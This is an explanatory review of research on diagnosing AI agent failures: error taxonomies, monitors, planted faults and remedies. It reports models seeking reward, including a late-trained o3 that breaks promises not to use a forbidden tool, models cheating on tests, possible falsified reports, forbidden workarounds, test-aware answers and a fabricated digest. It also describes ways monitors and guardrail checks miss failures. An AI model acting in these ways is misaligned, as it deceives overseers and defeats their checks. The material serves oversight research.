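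Some cases fall between an error and a violation. The same investigators gave Kimi K2 Thinking a small programming task that it could complete properly only by fixing many existing errors. In 13% of attempts, it used a workaround that its instructions ruled out. If it was trying to avoid work, fewer existing errors should have led to fewer workarounds, and they did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised somebody else to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The investigators then let it choose how closely a reviewer would inspect the result. It did not choose the weaker inspection more often after a workaround, so they found no sign of concealment. They concluded that the model was taking the easier route, but they could not show that it believed the user would object. This is closer to the ward where everyone skips the comparison when it is busy than to a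 slip or sabotage.

The reasons a model gives can suggest hypotheses for such tests, but they are a poor guide to which causes matter most. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson had Kimi K2.5 improve an email to investors after it had read documents about the main client's use of the company's product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical concerns from the documents reduced this to 35%. That was about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Some causes also hid others. Changing the client's country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference until the researchers had removed several stronger factors.

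*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's motive by experiment instead of inferring it from a transcript. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

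Transcripts do not reliably show why a model answered as it did, because a model can act on its expectations about a grader without writing them down, and what it writes often does not match what it then does. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt does not reliably solve this problem, because some models recognise the statement as a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to prefer.

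The method, which the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes in detail, changes the model's beliefs through further training:

1. Write thousands of artificial articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
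3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on it.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the grader opposes it

The documents need to say explicitly that the user or developer opposes what the grader prefers. If they mentioned only the grader's preference for a certain style of code, a model might adopt that style because it inferred that users would like it too.

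Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this more to weak training of that model than to the measurement. That is plausible, but they could not establish it from the same results.

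They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
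| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A single transcript from either version might show the same broken promise, but the experiment showed that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, while the early version's depended on this much less. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. So did a test of harmless choices of programming style, where the gap in the grader's favour generally grew during training but gaps between other parties changed little.

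Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap on one style choice rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for Redwood's version. It rose only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

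The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The additional training could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the early version, for example, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because both drew attention to honesty. A small gap on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the grader might not influence the model's behavior, or the model might not have recalled the documents during the task.

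The method also measures a tendency of the model, so it cannot show why a particular promise was broken. But it helps more in choosing a remedy than a label such as "dishonest statement" does. If a model breaks promises because its instructions conflict, clearer instructions should help. If it breaks them because it expects a reward, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the behaviour may only teach it what the grader rewards in that setting. The developer would then have to test its honesty again where it expects a different reward.

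## How can a taxonomy be validated beyond agreement?

Raters can agree perfectly on a label that is too broad to be useful, such as "the model made a mistake." Real taxonomies can have a milder version of this problem. Cemri and colleagues had a model judge diagnose the failures of successive versions of an olympiad mathematics system as a program repeatedly redesigned it. The judge reported a violation of instructions in every version, and four other categories in about nine out of ten. Those labels may all have been correct, but they would hardly help an engineer tell a better version from a worse one.

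### Three criteria from human factors

O'Connor notes that there is no standard method for evaluating a classification system, and borrows three criteria from the psychologist Edwin Fleishman. A taxonomy has internal validity if it is logically organised and has no more categories than it needs, so that novices can apply it reliably after little training. It has external validity if it achieves the purpose it was designed for. The third criterion, which Fleishman called utilitarian, is whether the taxonomy is useful and efficient.

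O'Connor tested the 147-code version of HFACS for internal validity by comparing aviators' labels with one another, and for external validity by comparing them with two psychologists' labels. O'Connor did not test usefulness separately, arguing only that the military could not track trends without reliable and accurate labels. Such labels are a sensible minimum, but a taxonomy could produce them and still not help prevent accidents.

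Researchers who study models can test more than this, because they can plant an error or try several remedies on the same failure.

| Criterion | Tests for a taxonomy of model errors |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Do raters agree? Do the categories overlap? |
| External validity | Do the labels match those of experts? Do they separate failures from successes? Do raters recover planted errors? Does the list cover new failures, new models and new tasks? |
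| Usefulness | Does the remedy for a category work better than a remedy for a different one, at the same cost? |

### Matching expert labels

Cemri and colleagues tested AdaMAST's generated categories against human labels from the TRAIL benchmark, whose annotators had sorted the errors in 117 transcripts of research tasks into 20 categories. AdaMAST generated 29 categories without access to those labels. A panel of four language models then labelled the transcripts with each set of categories, under the same instructions. The panel's agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.682 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 with TRAIL's.

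This is surprising, because the people had used the benchmark's categories. One possible reason is that the generated categories are more specific. Six of them, including one for confusing two entities and one for using the wrong date, correspond to the single TRAIL category "incorrect problem identification". A model may recognise an error more easily when the category's description is narrow.

However, both figures are for three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. When Cemri and colleagues compared labels across TRAIL's 20 categories, agreement was only about 0.34.

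The result also depends on how many of the four models have to report an area before it counts as present.

| Panel | One model is enough | Two must agree | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models, working separately | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| Four copies of GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| Four different models that cite evidence and discuss it | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

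The 0.682 comes from the most lenient rule. Cemri and colleagues give only one figure for TRAIL's own categories, so it is unclear whether the generated list would still score higher under a stricter rule. Discussion and cited evidence made the panel's results depend much less on the choice of rule, which is a good reason to require both.

Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. TRAIL's annotators were not always consistent, and a taxonomy that reproduced their labels exactly would reproduce their mistakes too.

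### Separating failures from successes

A category that describes a cause of failure should appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues checked this on 17 command-line tasks that one system had attempted five times each, with mixed results. Comparing attempts at the same tasks matters because hard tasks might produce both more errors and more failures. The judge assigned a median of four categories to failed attempts and three to successful ones. Choosing the attempt with the fewest categories would give a success 67% of the time, compared with 58% for a random choice.

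That is a real but modest signal, and part of it could come from length, since a longer attempt offers more opportunities for error. Counting categories also hides large differences in how strongly each one predicts failure. In 150 attempts at software repairs, of which 34% failed, the judge recorded an overly broad change to the code 12 times, and 11 of those attempts failed. It recorded a partial test run reported as a full success 61 times, but only 41% of those attempts failed.

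*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast from applying MAST to agents that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems. The last column below is an added calculation that assumes half of all runs fail.

| Category and model | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Chance that a run with this label failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition, Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 59% | 55% |
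| Incorrect verification, Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | just over 80% |
| Incorrect verification, Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 66% |
| Incorrect verification, GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 65% |

An overseer who sees an agent repeating steps learns little about whether it will succeed. Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem. The category could still be worth recording, because repetition costs money even when the task succeeds.

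The result for incorrect verification needs some caution because MAST uses that label when an agent approves a wrong output, so the definition already contains part of the outcome. A judge with access to the outcome can apply the label to almost any failed run in which the agent checked its work. A fair test of separation would hide the outcome from the raters. Even then, a category that predicts failure may be a symptom of it rather than a cause.

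### Planting an error and asking for its name

The benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains planted errors, so researchers know in advance which step is faulty. The same method can test whether raters give an error the right name. For the dosing failure, researchers could take a transcript in which the model correctly answered 240 mg, change the last line to 270 mg, and see whether raters unaware of the change chose "constraint dropped". *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, points out that planting also helps with faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

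*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale with MAST's 14 categories. It started from successful runs by teams of agents on maths, programming, science and general tasks. A language model then altered an agent's instructions or replaced its response, so that the agent made a chosen kind of error. Like *Who&When Pro*, *Aegis* kept only the runs that then failed.

This produced 9,533 failures with known labels. Kong and colleagues then asked other models to name the faulty agents and their errors in 600 of them. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. On naming the error type, random guessing scored 11, general-purpose models without special training scored between 15 and 23, and the best specially trained model scored 27.5. Naming the faulty agent was easier, with scores of up to 42 without special training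 and 77 with it.

Newer models might do better than these older ones, but a low score does not show whether the judge or the taxonomy is at fault. If the planted error is an agent withholding a fact, and a second agent then approves the incomplete answer, a judge that reports only the poor check gets no credit, even though that error is real. The model that planted the error may also have produced a poor example of the category. Having people label the same transcripts would help separate these explanations. If they also failed to recover the planted labels, the problem would more likely be the definitions or the planted examples than the judge.

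In some cases the transcript does not contain the evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten kinds of fault in the software around agents, such as failed tools, delays and messages sent to the wrong agent. These are not reasoning errors, but the experiment is a useful template because it included 25 normal runs and checked that each planted fault had taken effect. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing.

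Results for individual faults varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-v4-pro included a failed tool among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases, but a bypassed guardrail in only one of 25. A guardrail is a check that should block prohibited requests, and the planted fault made it record a pass that looked the same as a legitimate one. Showing models a normal run of the same task helped with some other faults. For Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, it raised detection of oversized inputs by 55 percentage points, but it did not help with the guardrail. Rewriting the definition of a bypassed guardrail would help only if the judge also knew which requests the guardrail should have blocked.

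Two other projects suggest refinements. *SSCBench* (2026) plants a fault only if the agent has already solved the task without one. It separately records whether the agent adopted the false information, since an agent may notice a planted error and ignore it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) compared normal runs with runs containing a planted delay. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, delaying a single model call by one second lengthened the run by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 14. Some of the added time is probably ordinary variation between runs, so comparing one normal run with one faulty run gives weak evidence of the fault's effect.

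### Does the list stop growing?

Planted errors can test only the categories already on a list, so they cannot reveal a missing one. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that no finite list can cover every failure in open-ended use, because new tasks and tools can keep producing failures that the existing remedies do not fix. In a fixed deployment, where the tasks, tools, documents and standards stay the same, they expect the list to level off. Their proposed limit on its growth is:

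categories found ≤ *A* + σ × ln(*T*)

*T* is the number of failures examined, and *A* and σ are constants for that deployment. If σ is 1.85, their planning value, and growth stays close to the limit, finding five more categories takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

The evidence for this curve is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated σ from the final sizes of published taxonomies, without tracking how any of them grew. One of those taxonomies was ErrorAtlas, whose designers told the model to produce at most 25 categories, so its final count of 17 partly reflects that limit.

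Other curves are plausible and would greatly change how many failures an overseer needs to read. The number of different words in a text, for example, grows roughly with the square root of its length. If error categories grew that way, going from 20 to 25 categories would take about 1.6 times as many failures, not 15 times. An overseer who had read 1,000 failures would need to read about 600 more, rather than 14,000 more.

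Arbuzov and colleagues report that nobody had yet published a curve of the number of categories against the number of failures for any taxonomy of model errors. Cemri and colleagues later came close by generating separate lists of categories from 5, 10, 20 and 40 transcripts of maths problems. The lists had 13, 17, 16 and 21 categories, with no clear sign of levelling off. But a language model wrote each list afresh, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

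An overseer can estimate, with little effort, the chance that the next failure will belong to an unseen category by labelling failures in random order and noting when each category first appears. The standard Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of categories seen exactly once divided by the number of failures. If eight categories have each appeared exactly once in 400 failures, the chance is about 2%.

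Measuring coverage works only if raters can propose new categories. A list with an "other" category covers everything by definition, so the overseer should report how many failures end up there. Pitre and colleagues used a stronger check by having people describe errors before seeing the list. A few categories usually account for most of the labels, so a list that fits 98% of failures could still lack a category for the most serious one, such as an error that kills a patient.

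### Transfer to new models and tasks

A taxonomy that has stopped gaining categories may need new ones when the system changes. During the redesign of the olympiad system, Cemri and colleagues had to add categories for failures that appeared only in later versions. HFACS had a similar problem when investigators moved it from aviation to diving.

To test transfer, researchers should keep the definitions fixed and repeat the earlier tests on a new model or task. Jha and colleagues' results are a partial test of this kind, because MAST's developers built it by studying teams of agents doing programming and mathematics. Incorrect verification was a warning sign for all three models, but a stronger one for Gemini 3 Flash, where it was almost five times as common in failures as in successes, compared with about twice as common for the other two.

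A judge trained to apply the categories may transfer less well than the definitions do. Kong and colleagues tested their best trained model on Who&When, whose failures were not planted. It scored 9.9 for identifying the type of error, barely above the 8.7 for random guessing. With longer training, scores on planted errors kept rising while scores on Who&When fell, which suggests the model was learning the style of the planted errors. The comparison is imperfect because a language model converted Who&When's written explanations into MAST categories.

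Good results on a new task can also be misleading. In one of Cemri and colleagues' experiments, a list generated from olympiad mathematics helped pick out successful command-line attempts about as well as the list made for those tasks. Most of the benefit probably came from the rest of the selection method. A transfer test therefore needs an irrelevant list for comparison.

### Matched and mismatched remedies

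The most demanding test of a taxonomy is whether the remedy for a category fixes that category's failures better than a remedy meant for another category. Cemri and colleagues came close to this test when they used a list from the wrong subject to guide the redesign of a question-answering system. The list from the right subject did better by 2.2 and 4.5 percentage points, but on 40 questions even the larger gap is less than two questions.

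A single study could combine this test with the others. Suppose a hospital wants to validate a taxonomy for an agent that prepares medicine orders in a simulated ward:

1. Build the taxonomy from one set of transcripts. Freeze the definitions, and write a remedy for each category before collecting any test results.
2. Collect new transcripts, including successes. Have one group of people describe any errors in their own words. Have a second group apply the categories without knowing which runs succeeded.
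3. Mix in runs with planted errors, along with runs that went through the same process unchanged.
4. Randomly assign the real failures in each category to the matched remedy, a remedy for another category, a general check for anything wrong, or a plain rerun.
5. Apply the same remedies to successful runs, to find out how often they break something that worked.
6. Repeat everything with a newer model, without editing the definitions.

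The plain rerun is essential because many failures disappear on a second attempt, as they did in Huang and colleagues' experiment with maths problems. The general check should have the same computing budget as the remedies. It should also receive the same evidence, or the matched remedy might do better only because it had more information. Graders should not know which remedy a run received. Cemri and colleagues had to delete category names from transcripts before grading them, because some agents had those names in their instructions and might have mentioned them.

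The invented results below show the percentage of failures that each option repairs.

| Kind of failure | Compare with the limit | Reread the source | List untried options | General check | Plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | **70** | 40 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| Misread document | 30 | **65** | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| Gave up early | 30 | 35 | **60** | 45 | 30 |

If the three kinds are equally common, the matched remedies (in bold) repair 65% of failures on average, the mismatched ones 34% and the general check 48%. The taxonomy is useful here because the best remedy changes from row to row. If rereading the source repaired 65% of every kind of failure, the hospital could use it every time without classifying the failure first.

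These figures assume that every label is right. If only 60% are, and the wrong labels are spread evenly, the matched approach repairs 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 34, or about 53%, only four points better than the general check. Below about 46% accuracy, the general check would do better. The study should therefore test the remedies twice, once with careful human labels and once with labels from the monitor the hospital would use.

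Labelling accuracy also determines how large the study has to be. By a conventional calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the hospital would need about 135 failures in each group to distinguish 65% from 48%, and about 2,100 in each to distinguish 53% from 48%.

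## Do error categories make monitors better?

Error categories can serve as a checklist for a monitor while an agent works, as criteria for choosing among finished runs, or as labels for training a model that checks individual steps. A fair test compares each use with a monitor that has the same information and effort available but no categories. Only some of the experiments include that comparison, and in those the categories themselves usually add little.

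### A checklist during the run

Cemri and colleagues tested checklists on 50 software repairs, with the agent acting as its own monitor. At set points, it stopped, compared its recent steps with a list of failures, and tried to fix any it found before continuing. After three failed attempts to fix a problem, it had to report the problem instead of claiming success.

They ran the test in two harnesses, SWE-agent (with GPT-5) and Claude Code (with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5). The table shows the share of repairs that succeeded.

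| What guided the agent's checks | SWE-agent, one run | Claude Code, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection on its own work | 60% | Not tested |
| MAST's fixed list of 14 categories | 68% | 67.3% |
| List generated by AdaMAST | 70% | 70.7% |

SWE-agent solved five more tasks with free-text reflection than with no reflection, and four more than that with MAST's list. It solved one more task with the generated list than with MAST's in a single run, which is no evidence that the generated list is better. The generated list also had an advantage, because Cemri and colleagues generated it from SWE-agent's attempts at the same 50 tasks.

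The generated list helped with some failures much more than others. A judge gave "unclean patch contents" as the main failure 13 times without added checks and never with the list. But superficial testing was the main failure 12 times without the list and 14 times with it. An agent can tidy a patch quickly once reminded, but proper testing takes more work, and a reminder may not be enough.

In Claude Code, the agent succeeded in 106 of 150 attempts with the generated list and 96 without added checks. But the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose only from 27 to 28, and seven of the ten extra successes came from tasks it still failed at least once. Cemri and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the list turned occasional successes into reliable ones.

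A further test better separates the effect of the list from that of the checking. The agent answered 133 questions that required calculations from documents, once with the generated list and once without it, with the same pauses and chances to repair its work each time. It answered 69 questions correctly with the list and 59 without it. It got 20 questions right only with the list and 10 only without it, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. When the scorer accepted any figure within 5% of the correct one, the gap fell to one question, so the list may mainly have helped the agent get figures exactly right.

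Trying a checklist is still reasonable because it costs so little. It required no extra model calls, and the average Claude Code task cost 54 cents with the generated list and 53 cents without it, not counting the one-time cost of making the list.

### Choosing among finished runs

If an agent has attempted a task several times, a monitor can try to pick an attempt that succeeded. Cemri and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using five recorded attempts at each. They turned the error categories into criteria. Some were questions for a model judge, and others were simple measures such as the number of retries. A program then kept the criteria that best separated successes from failures on other tasks.

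In three harnesses, the method raised the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points over a single attempt. In one of them, ForgeCode, it reached 89.9%, the highest score possible with those attempts. These results at first look like strong support for categories. The table gives the results for the other two harnesses and for a control in which the researchers used lists made for unrelated work.

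| How the monitor chose an attempt | Terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| General model judge, no failure list | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| MAST's list | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| List made for command-line tasks | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| List made for competitive programming | 73.0% | 70.1% |
| List made for olympiad maths | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| List made for university-level science | 71.9% | 72.4% |
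| Best possible choice | 77.5% | 80.5% |

Using a list made for other work, whether olympiad problems, competitive programming or science, made little difference. The programming and science lists came within 2.3 points of the matched list. Cutting the matched list from 44 categories to five left the score on Terminus-2 unchanged at 73.0%. Three of the four signals the program then kept appear to be simple counts, such as the number of errors in the transcript.

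Cemri and colleagues also replaced the taxonomy text with raw transcript excerpts of the same length. At three lengths, the taxonomy scored 72.3% each time, while the excerpts scored 75.3%, 72.3% and 75.0%. They acknowledge that the selection program and the simple measures account for most of the gain. An overseer could probably get much of the same benefit by running a task five times and learning which general signs of trouble predict failure.

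Huang and colleagues scored attempts by the type of each error and by what happened to it afterwards. A fabrication counted for more than an unnecessary action, and an error the agent had repaired counted for less than one carried into later work. They divided the total by the length of the transcript and chose the attempt with the lowest score. On 132 research tasks, this method picked a correct attempt 24% to 27% of the time, compared with 18% to 21% for an existing step checker and 18% to 20% for a random choice. On 64 maths problems, it beat two other step checkers by only one to three problems.

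These results suggest that a judge looking for specific errors can be more useful on agent transcripts than a step checker. But Huang and colleagues did not test versions that ignored the error types or ignored recovery, so the improvement could come from considering either one.

### When an audit condemns a successful run

Recovery matters a great deal when a monitor has to decide whether a run succeeded. Cemri and colleagues gave this task to two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures a model recognises.

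Adding the taxonomy to the prompt made little difference. On maths problems, the smaller model scored 0.90 with no information about past failures and between 0.90 and 0.925 with the taxonomy. The larger model scored 0.85 with no such information and between 0.825 and 0.858 with the taxonomy. On command-line tasks, neither model did better with the taxonomy than with no information. The taxonomy did as well as a much longer collection of past transcripts, as Cemri and colleagues emphasise, but the collection hardly helped on the command-line tasks either.

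The models then had to go through the taxonomy one category at a time, citing evidence for each error, before giving a verdict. This lowered balanced accuracy on the maths problems by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real errors and predicted failure even when the agent had recovered and reached the right answer.

A drop of this size could make a monitor very annoying to use. If it recognised 95% of failures but had a balanced accuracy of 0.70, it would pass only 45% of successful runs. Many successful runs do contain errors, though, and in Huang and colleagues' data, 51 of the 225 errors in successful runs carried over into later work unrepaired.

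Even with the audit, the models could still tell good runs from bad ones. Given one of each, they gave the successful run the higher chance of success 87% to 92% of the time. An overseer could keep the audit and use a sample of runs with known outcomes to set a higher threshold for raising an alarm. Asking whether each error was still affecting the work at the end might also help, though Cemri and colleagues did not test this.

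This result is compatible with the better results with checklists in SWE-agent, because a false alarm does less harm there. An agent that wrongly flags its own patch may lose a few minutes rechecking it, whereas a monitor's false alarm about a finished run can cause someone to throw away good work.

### Teaching a step checker the types of error

A step checker, usually called a process reward model, is trained to score each step of a piece of reasoning. Its scores can help pick the best of several solutions or guide a model towards a better next step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) says such a checker can be over-critical and reject a correct step, or under-critical and accept a wrong one.

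Training labels usually mark a step only as right or wrong. Adding the type of error might make the checker less likely to overlook a class of mistakes. For example, a checker that had mostly learned to spot bad arithmetic could accept the dosing failure because the multiplication is correct.

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) present a checker called PathFinder-PRM in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*. It first predicts separately whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps, then uses both predictions to score the step. For comparison, they trained a version that also worked in two stages but predicted only whether there was an error of any kind.

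In *FG-PRM*, an older study, Li, Luo and Du (2024) used six error types, including miscalculation, contradiction of an earlier step and fabrication. They had a language model insert errors of each type into correct solutions and trained a separate checker for each type. They compared these checkers with a single checker trained on the same solutions without the type labels.

| Test | With error types | Without error types |
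|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-PRM: find the first wrong step | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| PathFinder-PRM: detect subtle errors | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| PathFinder-PRM: guide a model to correct answers | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| FG-PRM: choose correct answers, school maths | 94% | 89% |
| FG-PRM: choose correct answers, harder maths | 57% | 54% |

Error types helped in every row of the table, which makes this the most consistent evidence that categories can improve a monitor. But the practical gains are less certain. The 2.9-point gain in guiding a model is an average over six sets of problems, and nearly all of it comes from two small competitions, with 30 and 40 questions, where the version with error types solved six more problems in total. Taking the most common of eight answers, without a checker, scored 48.0%, almost the same as PathFinder-PRM.

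The comparison by Li and colleagues also changed both the labels and the number of checkers, since it set six specialised checkers against one. A single checker trained to handle all six error types was worse at detecting errors than the six separate ones, so some of the benefit may have come from having more checkers.

The error types can also be unreliable as training labels. Pala and colleagues started mostly from human judgements of whether a step was wrong, but a language model decided the type of error. Planting errors avoids this problem. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) inserted an error of a known type at a known step in formally verified chains of logic, then recalculated everything that followed from it. A checker trained on these chains raised the average score for choosing among eight answers to logic questions from 0.528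 to 0.591 with one base model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with another.

The benefit transferred only weakly to mathematics, where the score for finding the first error rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning. They also did not compare typed labels with untyped ones, so the gains may come from the precise locations of the errors rather than their types.

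A checker may gain more from seeing the steps that follow the one it is checking. The checker in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) assesses every step on four criteria: whether it fits the earlier steps, whether later steps make good use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it serves the original problem. Seeing the later steps reduced the share of cases in which the checker put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped treating useful detours as mistakes.

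That is encouraging for reviewing finished work, and it is consistent with the finding that audits reject runs in which the agent recovered from an error. It is less helpful for a monitor that has to intervene before the agent's next action, because the later steps have not happened yet. The agent would first have to write out a possible continuation, which takes time and might not match what it then does.

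### Failures that are not on the list

All of these monitors look for errors that a person or a model has already described. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined what such checks missed in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 additional checks on its rules and settings. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. The incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

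In one incident, a malformed character in some collected text caused a request to fail, and the system saved the error messages instead of a summary of the owner's notes. A language model then looked for a theme in them, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and sent it as a routine digest. The story was plausible because Hugging Face is a real platform for sharing AI models. The most important fix was a small change that kept error messages out of the data.

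A checklist for the final model might have included "fabrication", and a judge with access to the news could perhaps have caught the false story. But nobody would have found the malformed character or the misplaced error messages from that label. The model was summarising the material it received, much like the models given the mistranslated puppy problems.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. In 12 of the 15 cases, the original checks had failed because nobody had thought to examine the relevant aspect of the system.

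The zero is less surprising than it sounds, because a failure that the checks caught immediately would not have counted as a silent incident. It therefore doesn't show how many failures the checks prevented. No category applied to those 12 incidents, so better definitions or more consistent raters would not have helped catch them.

A person reading the system's messages found about 70% of the silent failures, often by noticing something as vague as a digest that seemed shallow. This figure is limited as evidence because the study covers one system with an unusually attentive owner, many of the incidents were ordinary software faults, and Wu and an AI assistant classified them without independent raters. It also excludes failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

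A check for a known category can also fail silently. Wu deliberately broke something to test a new check, got no alarm, and found that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success every time. An overseer who sees no dropped constraints for a month could test the monitor the same way, by planting a dose above the limit.

Wu set aside half an hour a week to look for failures without a category, reading the output as an ordinary user would and fixing nothing. Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's messages. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs. One made it wrongly report that a message had been cut short.

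## Does knowing the category lead to a better fix?

An overseer who labels a failure before trying to fix it is betting that the remedy for that category will work better than a general one, such as trying again. Suppose a matched remedy succeeds with probability *s*, a mismatched one with probability *m*, and the general remedy with probability *g*. If the label is right with probability *p*, choosing remedies by label succeeds with probability:

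*ps* + (1 − *p*)*m*

As long as a matched remedy works better than a mismatched one, this beats the general remedy when:

*p* > (*g* − *m*) / (*s* − *m*)

In a hypothetical case, a remedy that matches the error works half the time, a mismatched one never works, and retrying works 30% of the time. Choosing a remedy by the error's label then beats retrying only if the label is right more than 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, of the time. Independent raters disagree about categories often enough that an overseer can't assume labels are that accurate. If a mismatched remedy still worked 20% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%.

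Diagnosis also takes time and money, and if labelling a transcript takes as much of both as another attempt, the matched remedy should be compared with two fresh attempts. Two independent attempts that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance of at least one success, which is better than the matched remedy even with perfect labels. But attempts are seldom independent, because an agent often fails twice for the same reason, and someone still has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

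A fix can repair a single run, change the software around the model, or change the model through training. Putting an error in the wrong category does the least damage in a single run, because the overseer can try another fix. Training based on the wrong category could affect every later task.

### Repairing a single run

Luan and colleagues tested whether repairing a failed run works better than starting again. They used the 536 failed web tasks that their annotators had labelled, and paired each of their four categories with a kind of repair:

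| Category | Repair |
|---|---|
| Violating a constraint | Point out the constraint and the conflicting behaviour; ask for an alternative that complies |
| Repeating steps or stalling | Point out the repetition and the unfinished goal; ask for an action that makes progress |
| Leaving a technical problem unresolved | Point out the problem and the evidence for it; require a solution before the agent continues |
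| Acting inconsistently with a plan or its results | Set out the plan, the action and the result; ask for a decision that resolves the conflict |

The instruction the agents received was less tailored than it appears in this table. The software filled in a single template with the category names and evidence from the transcript.

Ordinary code first flagged suspicious steps and suggested categories, which a model judge confirmed or rejected. The software then replayed the recorded run up to the chosen step, added the instruction, and let the agents continue. Each failure got one such repair, while the methods that restarted the run got up to three attempts.

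| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Guided repair at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |
| Fresh attempt without feedback | 3 | 6.9% |
| Fresh attempt after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Fresh attempt with general criticism | 3 | 3.7% |
| General instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| General instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |

Guided repair beat fresh attempts on all three agent systems: 25.0% versus 3.8% on CrewAI, 18.8% versus 8.8% on Magentic-One, and 16.4% versus 8.2% on AG2. Reflection and general criticism did not beat fresh attempts on any of them.

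The size of the advantage is doubtful, because the fresh attempts may have been unusually weak. In those attempts, agents were instructed to give only the final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which could have discouraged them from looking for it. The logs also record only 1,021 model calls for what must have been more than 1,500 attempts, so either the logs are incomplete or many attempts ended almost as soon as they began.

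The experiment also leaves open whether the categories helped. Guided repair had a category name, evidence from the transcript and a better choice of step, while the general instruction had none of these. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the choice of step from the guidance. They also did not try the same step and evidence with the wrong category name, which would have shown whether the name mattered.

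A correct final answer may not mean that the repair worked. In one task, the question was how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. A fresh attempt produced the accepted answer, 30%, but according to its output, it relied on general historical patterns instead of the required data. Starting again because of a false alarm could also lose a good result. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

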